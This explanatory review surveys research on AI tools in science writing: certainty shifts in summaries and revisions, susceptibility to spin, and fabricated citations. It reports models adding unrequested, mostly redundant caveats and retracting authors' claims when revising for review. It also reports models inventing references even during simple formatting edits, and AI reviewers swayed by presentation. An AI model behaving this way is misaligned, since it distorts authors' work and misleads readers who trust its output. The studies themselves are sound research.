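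If every sentence had an independent 20% chance of becoming surer at each pass, and none ever changed back, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would be surer after five passes. The shift does build up, but much more slowly than that. Reversals probably explain little of the gap, because sentences that had become surer rarely went back. A likelier reason is that some sentences shift easily and others hardly at all. Half of the sample already sounded certain, and a sentence like "The right lung is clear" has no hedge to lose. If that half could never become surer and the other half had a 40% chance at each pass, 20% of all sentences would still be surer after the first pass, but only 46% after five.

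In X-ray reports, the changes could be gradual. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and finally effusions that "are present". With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first pass, and the rate then levelled off. X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific sentences, which may leave more for later passes to remove, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

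In practice, a person may correct AI-written text before passing it on. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied clinicians at University of California Health, where two commercial AI tools draft medical notes from conversations with patients. They looked at the passages that clinicians had reworded across 62,811 sections of notes. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added a hedge to passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed every hedge from the passages they reworded. When clinicians swapped one hedge for another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly".

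That is only limited evidence that the drafts sounded too certain, because the clinicians' wording was over 40% longer than the wording it replaced. The number of hedges per thousand words hardly changed, from about 29 to about 30. A clinician may also add doubt because of something that never came up in the conversation, in which case the draft distorted nothing.

### Abstracts and discussion sections

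If a tool has only the abstract, certainty can also shift before any rewriting starts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts state results more strongly than the rest of the paper. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, read full articles from eight journals and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The analysis covered the 14,149 articles with all three ratings.

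In six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The abstract had the strongest version in some journals and the conclusion in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the claim was about equally strong in all three sections.

The study used one model and one publisher, MDPI, whose journals may not be typical. It excluded articles without separate discussion and conclusion sections, which removed 84% of the humanities sample. Thelwall did not compare the model with human readers because the question was how a model reads these sections. More importantly, the model had access to the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the ratings don't show what it would have written from the abstract alone.

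Even so, the result points to a problem that better rewriting can't fix. For most papers, Asta starts from the abstract, which often states findings with more certainty than the full paper. A faithful summary of the abstract would score zero for certainty distortion, but a reader of the full paper would be less sure of the finding than a reader of the summary.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used classifiers to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news stories, and found that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts and overstate those from limitations sections. Part of this pattern may come from how papers are written rather than from what journalists do, because strongly worded findings have more room to be toned down.

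### Revising a paper for review

So far, the evidence mostly suggests that AI tools make findings sound more certain, at least with smaller models. The results are quite different when authors ask a model to improve their own text.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise each one "so that it holds up under peer review". Another model listed the 482 claims in the originals and recorded whether and how each revision changed them. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings. It counted as retracted if the revising model wrote that the claim didn't hold, hadn't been shown, or held only in a narrower form.

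GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. Softening rose gradually across OpenAI's models, from 15% with GPT-4o to 28% with GPT-5.5, but no model before GPT-6 Astra retracted as much as 1%.

The revisions also added caveats that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a warning that the results "do not establish" some broader conclusion. The original text had 0.04 of these caveats per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra's revisions had 0.94, or roughly one per paragraph. When the researchers asked only for polishing, every model stayed near the original rate. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning revision for review, brought back most of GPT-6 Astra's caveats. Asking it to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced more than any other request. Asking it to maximize the chance of acceptance had a much smaller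 effect, so high stakes alone don't explain the behaviour.

To check whether the caution was justified, two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's answers to the request about reviewers' concerns. They agreed that 18 had been retracted. Both thought the retraction was warranted in 13 cases and unnecessary in one. The students did not agree that any of the 18 was well supported. Eight were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and another eight were explanations that the results could neither confirm nor refute. For example, one paper attributed a result to shorter sentences being easier to interpret, without separating length from other features of its data.

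The students rated the added caveats less favorably. They judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 of the 60 redundant (true but of no use to a careful reader), 16 warranted, and three wrong. GPT-6 Astra was thus fairly good at finding overstated claims, but much worse at detecting when a paragraph already had enough qualifications.

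These are small numbers from one field. The model that tracked the claims also marked 46 of the 58 as retracted, far more than the 18 that both students agreed on, so the 7.9% may be too high. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the other models is more reliable, because GPT-6 Astra also retracted the most when two other models did the tracking.

Asking an AI tool to correct only grammar can still change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with comments from a human expert. The models changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, even when told to correct only grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps", which made the claim more certain, and added a condition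 about implementing the cars efficiently, which made it narrower. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini to write an essay were more likely to take no side.

*SciZoom* found that hedging became less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived. Words such as "may", "could" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI revision mostly added caution, and *SciZoom* attributes it to AI-assisted writing removing hedges.

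That is possible, particularly with the older models that most of those authors would have used, but the timing alone can't establish it. Thelwall cites earlier research that found hedging in the journal *Science* was already declining between 1997 and 2021. A count of hedging words would also miss much of what GPT-6 Astra adds, such as the strong caveat "These findings do not establish general applicability", which contains none of the words on the list.

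### What AI reviewers reward

Authors have a reason to keep redundant caveats if the reviewer is also a model. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the revisions from 1 to 10. Versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall than versions that were only polished. When the researchers had another model delete only the unsupported caveats from 144 of these revisions, the average score fell by 0.82 points.

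Part of that fall may reflect lost content, since it was larger where the deletions were longer. The AI reviewers were also told to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, so a narrower claim should score well. But most of the caveats were redundant according to the full-paper check, and the AI reviewers still gave higher scores to paragraphs that included them.

Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's revisions found the defensive versions, with their caveats, harder to read. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5, but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

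Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about AI reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a tentative version of each of 504 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, with instructions to leave the science unchanged. All six AI reviewers tended to prefer the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 40% of the papers and lower for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers, and only the tentative version for 2.8%.

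The two results may not conflict, because the experiments tested different kinds of caution. The tentative papers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, so they sounded unsure throughout. The caveats in Liao and colleagues' study were about particular conclusions that the results don't support. A reviewer could plausibly read such a caveat as an answer to an objection, but see a paper full of "appears" and "may" as weak. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of caution. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two of the six reviewers, while tentative versions scored lower than the originals with all six. The penalty for heavy hedging is therefore better established than any reward for confidence.

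### Why summaries and revisions pull in different directions

Length accounts for some of the difference. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, which makes sense if hedges are among the easiest words to cut. Revisions for peer review don't need to be shorter. When Liao and colleagues had models review and revise paragraphs three times each, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. But length can't explain all of the difference, because in news-style rewriting, several models raised certainty in about half of the sentences whose length changed by no more than one word.

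The request probably matters more. Asking for the main finding encourages the model to state it plainly, and asking for a paragraph that will survive review encourages it to look for objections. The polishing test is good evidence for this because GPT-6 Astra was given the same paragraphs each time and added caveats only when it was instructed to do more than polish.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful relationship. They suggest that models may instead have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, or that later training may have favoured decisive answers, but they tested neither explanation.

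The choice of model also matters. In another test, Liao and colleagues gave the twelve models a list of a paper's methods and results, without the authors' interpretation, and asked for a discussion paragraph. This task is closer to summarizing than revising, and the instructions didn't mention review. GPT-6 Astra still added 0.98 unsupported caveats per 100 words, while no other model added more than 0.22. It might therefore also summarize papers more cautiously than the models Belem and colleagues tested, but their experiments ended in May 2026 and didn't include it.

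GPT-5.4, the only model that both teams tested, shifted certainty in different directions depending on the task. When writing news, it lowered the certainty of scientific findings twice as often as it raised it. When paraphrasing X-ray sentences, it raised their certainty nearly six times as often as it lowered it. When revising for review, it softened 20% of the authors' claims. A researcher therefore can't correct for these shifts by discounting every AI-written claim by the same amount.

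If a short AI summary of an abstract leaves out certainty markers, they were probably hedges, since all five models tended to drop hedges. A paper that its authors revised with a recent GPT model may instead have too many caveats. Some will express the authors' own doubts, and others will be there only because someone asked the model to prepare the paper for a reviewer.

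## Do AI tools see through exaggeration in the papers themselves?

A summary can match a paper's scope and certainty exactly and still mislead, because the authors may have exaggerated their findings. Researchers call it spin when a study's authors make its results look better than the data show. In reporting a clinical trial, they might emphasize a secondary result that came out well and say little about the main one, use causal language when they measured only a correlation, or extend the result to patients they didn't study.

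### How often authors exaggerate, and how far experts fall for it

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model flagged possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 abstracts of psychiatric trials and meta-analyses (44.6%). When checked on abstracts already known to have spin or not, the model had missed no spin but wrongly flagged about 9% of the abstracts without it. If it made the same errors on the psychiatric abstracts, the true share would be about 39%.

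Spin also influences experts, but only moderately. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017), a review of 35 reports, describes a randomized trial by Boutron and colleagues in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Those who read abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a 0-to-10 scale (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial they read about 0.59 points less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem.

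Writers who work from exaggerated text tend to repeat the exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), who replicated the study, recount that exaggeration in the news was strongly associated with similar exaggeration in the press release, and that exaggerated releases didn't appear to win the research more coverage. A language model that summarizes a spun abstract is in much the same position as a journalist working from an exaggerated press release.

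### Thirty cancer trials, with and without spin

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave Boutron's abstracts and questions to 22 language models. Thirty of the abstracts came from cancer trials in which no primary outcome (the result a trial is designed to test) reached statistical significance, yet all thirty overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron and colleagues had rewritten each one without spin, staying within 25 words of the original length, and had replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

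One of the trials compared two drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewrite concluded that it "was not more effective". Both versions give the same numbers for the primary outcome. The rate of progression was 8% lower on treatment A, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The data therefore don't rule out that treatment A is somewhat worse, so "at least as effective" goes too far. They don't rule out a benefit either, so strictly the rewrite also goes too far.

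On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the experts' 0.71. Every model's increase was larger than the experts', ranging from 1.24 to 6.05 points, with small medical models at both extremes. Among the better-known models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings rose by 2.50 points and GPT-4o's by 3.13.

The comparison with experts probably makes the models look somewhat more easily swayed by exaggeration than they were. A model that uses the whole scale will show a larger difference than a person who rates most treatments between 4 and 6. Some rewrites also included results that the original had left out, so a careful reader of the abstract alone could reasonably rate the two versions differently. But these problems aren't enough to explain a gap of this size in all 22 models.

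Yun and colleagues later used GPT-4o to remove the spin from 150 abstracts in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average difference between the original and edited versions was 1.99 points. It may be smaller because GPT-4o left some of the spin in. No experts rated these abstracts for comparison.

The models' summaries also seem to have passed on nearly all of the spin without adding to it. Each model summarized the cancer abstracts in language a fifth grader could follow, and three models then rated the treatments from those summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings differed by 2.47 points between summaries of spun and unspun abstracts, compared with 2.50 points for the abstracts themselves. For GPT-4o mini, the differences were 3.59 and 3.57 points. These results show only how models read the summaries, because nobody tested them on people.

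A summary can report the facts of a trial and still repeat the spin, as happened with a leukemia trial in children. Given the spun abstract, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that treatment A helped the children's blood counts recover and stay better for longer, then added that it "didn't really change how long the kids lived". Given the unspun abstract, it wrote that treatment A "wasn't better than the regular medicine". A parent could find the survival result in either summary, but it is the main point only in the second.

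### Why a model can recognize spin and still fall for it

When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models answered correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right, yet spin still raised its ratings by 2.50 points.

Detecting spin and rating a treatment's benefit are different tasks. The request to detect spin defined it, mentioned trials without significant results, and gave a typical example, emphasizing a secondary outcome. Those instructions encourage a model to compare the conclusion with the numbers. The question about benefit included nothing similar, and the paper's conclusion already supplied an answer. Yun and colleagues also asked for only a score, with no explanation, so these models couldn't work through the results before answering. Making a model check for spin before rating the treatment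 narrowed the gap.

A more specific question gets much better answers from similar models. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary end point. Given the title and abstract, o1, a model from late 2024, was right for 97% of them. Given only the authors' conclusions, it was right for 92%, and it mistook for successes ten failed trials that it had classified correctly from the full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions didn't mention the primary end point. The trials were a random sample, not chosen for spin, so the task was easier than Yun's. Still, asking whether a trial met its primary end point directs a model to the results, while asking whether the treatment would benefit patients leaves room for it to adopt the authors' opinion.

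*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations but not from their stated grades* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model can work out and what it writes. It found that the model's internal numbers contain information about the strength of clinical evidence that its stated grades don't reflect.

The gap between what models judge and what they write also persists in the newest models, though on a different task. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes-or-no judgment, it correctly classified 98% of 40 new research questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between judgment and answer. The papers the models were given seem to have influenced their wording. In a related test, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that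 shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the models judged nearly all the questions to be open in both cases. An author's enthusiastic conclusion could influence a summary in the same way, even when the model would reject that conclusion if asked.

All the models in Yun's experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It had two models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers with more or less emphasis on favorable comparisons, among other changes, while keeping the results the same. Five models then reviewed every version. More emphasis on the comparisons raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and less emphasis lowered it by 0.30.

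Newer models still respond to how a paper is presented, but some respond much less than others. Claude Sonnet 5 took about a third of a point off the more modest versions, averaged over six kinds of rewriting, while GPT-5.5 hardly marked them down. The rewrites had to stay within what the evidence supported, so they tested emphasis rather than outright spin.

### Finding what the authors didn't mention

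Recognizing exaggeration in a paper often requires noticing what is missing, such as a comparison the researchers never made. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called LimitGen. The researchers planted 1,000 flaws in 500 papers on language processing, for example by removing the comparison with an established method or substituting an unsuitable dataset. They told each model which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design, and asked for the three most important limitations.

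In a sample of 100 papers, GPT-4o named the planted flaw 45.9% of the time, and human experts named it 82% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose to 61.9% when it also had related papers, which makes sense because noticing a missing comparison requires knowing what others in the field would have done. A group of GPT-4o mini agents that divided the work reached 54.8% without related papers and 72.5% with them.

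Xu and colleagues also compared the models' criticisms with real reviews of 1,000 conference submissions. Only about 16% of the limitations that either GPT-4o or the reviewers named for a paper appeared in both lists. Human reviewers often disagree with each other too, so the low overlap doesn't show that GPT-4o's criticisms were wrong. But human evaluators rated the soundness of those criticisms at only 2.84 out of 5, or 3.97 when the model had related papers. All of these models date from 2024. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews at three machine-learning conferences. One AI system in that comparison found fewer critical flaws than the human reviewers but more minor ones.

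Models do better when they are given both the claim and the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores how far a claim in a paper's abstract or introduction exceeds the evidence in the rest of the paper, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). James and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models picked out the evidence for each claim and scored the claim, once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments.

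James and colleagues rewrote a claim from one paper, without changing the evidence, to show how wording affects the scores. The paper was about how embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of sentences, move during training.

| Wording of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The movement towards the origin is one of several dynamics | 0.10 |
| Embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are better defined | 0.20 |
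| The inward movement is "consistent" and clarifies under-represented regions | 0.60 |
| The researchers "formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The evidence was measurements and plots, with no proof, so the highest score is clearly deserved. It is also an easy case that James and colleagues chose themselves.

On the full test set, GPT-5 mini's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of the eight models. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 0.65 after training on the eight models' scores. Both figures measure agreement with other AI models rather than with experts. James and colleagues also had two people with PhD-level training rate 30 claims, and these ratings had an agreement of 0.62 with the automated scores, where 1 is perfect. That is reasonable for such a subjective judgment, but 30 claims are too few to show how often the scores would mislead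 a reader.

### Matching experts on 24 cancer papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) provides the most favorable evidence on appraisal. Four models filled in a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers. The papers were about whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumors in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts per paper answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. Adding answers from GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano to the experts' answers didn't significantly change the group's overall agreement.

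"Match" is too strong a word for that result, because failing to find a difference across 24 papers doesn't establish that there is none. The phrase "at least as effective" in the breast cancer abstract has the same problem. The two Gemini 2.5 models did differ from the experts by being too lenient. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, but the Gemini models judged that it met 8 and 10 of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, including some that require experiments.

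When asked for a paper's limitations, the models tended to repeat the same ones with small changes, while the experts raised different points that complemented each other. This is partly because longer lists overlap more. Asking a second model may therefore add less than asking a second person. The models covered points from several experts and occasionally found an important limitation that all the experts had missed. But they often failed to comment on sample size and were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information.

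The models were especially poor at noticing when a paper contradicted itself. Given the full papers, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of the 13 contradictions a human evaluator had identified, and they found just one. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The study attributes the failure to the length of the papers. However, models given only the relevant passages also didn't have to find them, which is much of the difficulty when authors have buried a problem.

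A model can critique a study confidently and still misjudge it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests models on pairs of sound and weakened study designs, warns that models can give persuasive reasons for choosing the weaker design.

### Can a tool restore a missing caveat?

An AI tool asked only for a summary can't be relied on to restore a caveat that the paper left out. To do so, it needs text that contains the evidence for the caveat. If the abstract reports a failed primary outcome that the conclusion ignores, a current model can probably find it. If the problem appears only in the body of the paper, like the dropouts in the Lisbon trial, the abstract won't be enough. And if the paper leaves out an obvious comparison, the model may need related papers to notice.

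The instructions have to name what to check, because asking the model to be strict isn't enough. Li and colleagues found that a strict prompt lowered the reviewers' scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation. Asking whether a trial met its primary end point, or whether a particular claim goes beyond particular results, gives the model something definite to compare.

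Asking AI tools what the researchers didn't test may also help. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes and checks papers, includes a tool that looks for overstated claims. On five papers, it caught three of the five sentences that people had marked as overreaching. When it first had to list what each paper hadn't tested, it caught four, without raising more false alarms than before. The developers wrote the new rules after seeing the marked sentences, so this one-sentence improvement may not carry over to other papers.

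## How many citations in the literature are invented?

Unlike the errors discussed so far, which involve real papers, a fabricated citation refers to a work that doesn't exist. Fabricated citations are the easiest AI errors to count because people can check whether a work exists without understanding the science. Several teams counted them in 2026. One large audit found invented references in about one in 460 papers published in 2025, while other estimates are several times higher. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the teams counted.

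### How an invented reference gets into a paper

The simplest way to get an invented citation is to ask a chatbot for sources without letting it search. The result can be hard to tell from a real reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature for *Nature*, examine a fake reference that an AI model produced for a 2025 study. It credits a review of single-session mental health treatments to three psychologists. The first does study such treatments, and the other two have written papers with the first. The journal is real and the page numbers are plausible. The DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper) starts the way that journal's DOIs do, but it doesn't lead anywhere.

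Other invented citations are distorted versions of a real paper. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys of research on language models. Nine of them combined a real work's subject with the wrong authors and an altered title or venue. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, but gave the paper's correct number on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. A reader who looked up the number would find a real paper and might well think the reference was correct.

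Authors can also end up with invented references without asking for any. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers, the numbers that the US medical index gives to papers, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so published references matched nothing in public databases. The authors presumably started with real papers, which were lost when Copilot formatted the references. A PubMed identifier is only a number, so a model that doesn't look it up has almost no information about the paper.

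In a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) describes a friend who gave a model complete, correct references just before a deadline and asked it to fix minor formatting problems. The model added a paper that doesn't exist and listed the friend as one of its authors. 林 (2026) describes a similar case in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and it added an invented reference. Topaz checked the references but missed it, and a journal editor caught it.

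Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them.

### How often models invent references when asked

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), Naser asked ten models to give references on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI without using search. They returned 69,557 citations, and Naser looked up each one in three databases. The share without a confirmed match was about 42% overall and ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

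Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5 nano's rate was about twice GPT-5 mini's, and Llama 4 Scout's was 49.4%, compared with 33.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 mini's rate was far below GPT-4o mini's 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8%.

These rates are somewhat too high because Naser counted a citation as hallucinated unless its match scored at least 80 out of 100. Another model searched the web for a sample of citations and found that 71 of the 75 scoring 65 to 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 scoring lower. Most of the ten models tested are small and cheap, so the rates are weak evidence about the flagship models of late 2026.

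Every model did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1% hallucinated) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both figures are well above the overall 42%, so they must come from a harder subset of the requests. The gap between them makes sense, since recent papers are cited far less often in the models' training data.

Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requesting references causes the fabrication. That holds for plain questions, but Naser didn't test requests to edit text that already has references. Topaz and Jessica's friend asked for such edits, and neither requested new references.

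Search prevents most invented citations. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search-based tools for academic papers, and none was invented. Such tools can use ordinary code, rather than a language model, to confirm that every cited paper is among those the search returned.

### An audit of 111 million references

Authors may catch the references a model invents, so the model's error rate doesn't show how many reach the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among the 111 million in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025.

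They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o mini to help remove entries that weren't academic works and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They found matches for some of the rest on Google Scholar.

Even then, many unmatched references were real. Some papers cite obscure journals, and software sometimes garbles a title. Such failures also happened before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier rate as normal and estimated only the rise above it:

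fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

The method can't show whether any one reference is fake, but it cancels out ordinary errors as long as they stayed about as common as before.

| Archive | Contents | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
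| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four archives took in 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and Zhao and colleagues examined only a tenth of its papers, so the 146,932 figure depends heavily on scaling up from that sample.

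The estimate could be too low because a real title with invented authors counts as a match. So does a title that several papers cite consistently, so a fake could pass once enough people had copied it. The estimate could also be too high if authors began citing more work that the databases don't cover. Even a fairly small shift would matter when the rate is only 0.27%. But the rise appeared in all four archives, and it was larger in the arXiv subfields where more of the writing showed signs of AI (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers showed the same pattern, so AI is probably the main cause.

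Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.018 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few bad papers can't explain the increase. SSRN is a partial exception, because its share of papers with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points.

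On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%. Small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the manuscript before submission.

Invented references tend to credit people who are already well known. Their listed authors were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any actual researcher, but those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent authors, which suggests that models had supplied some of those too.

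Moderators and journals removed only a minority of the fabricated references. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those it accepted, but 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. arXiv's moderators don't routinely audit reference lists, so they probably rejected those manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

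That last figure leaves out preprints that never reached a journal, and editors reject some manuscripts. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that fake references led her to reject a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026. Journals seem to reject some of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the references in those they accept.

### Why the estimates differ

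An audit of similar size found far fewer fakes. *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, covers 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

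Zhao and colleagues report fabricated references as a share of all references, while the *Lancet* audit reports them per paper. At the end of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate was roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 27 per 10,000 references, about 20 times as high, although the two studies covered much the same archive.

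The most likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit left out many of the invented references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only with a made-up identifier or one belonging to another paper. The excluded 23% therefore probably contains most of the invented references.

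The *Lancet* audit also had a stricter matching rule. Its software compared each reference with the PubMed record its number pointed to, filtered out harmless differences such as shortened titles, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of four databases contained its title. About 91% of the references it labeled as fabricated really were. But Practical Neurology notes that the audit didn't estimate recall, the share of all fakes that it caught, so one in 277 is best read as a minimum. The twelvefold rise since 2023 is more reliable than the rate itself, because the same method produced every year's figure.

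Topaz and colleagues can't say how much of the rise is due to AI. Some of it may come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent papers. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025, which contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria.

*Nature*'s own count was much higher. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by risk, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

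That makes about 1.6% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher because the software had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. Naddaf and Quill apply the 1.6% rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimate that more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. This estimate isn't directly comparable to Zhao and colleagues' 146,932, which counts references in four archives rather than publications in the whole literature. A better comparison is their finding that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive.

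| Audit | When a reference counted as fabricated | Papers affected | References affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central, August 2025 | Title unmatched, beyond the earlier rate | Rise of at least 2 points | 0.27% |
| Topaz and colleagues, 2025 | Has a PubMed number, but no database has the title | 0.22% | About 0.013% at year's end |
| Naddaf and Quill, 2025 | Hand check of the riskiest publications found no such work | About 1.6% | Not reported |
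| İlter, September 2025 to January 2026 | Hand check found no such work | 4 of 50 surveys | 0.14% |

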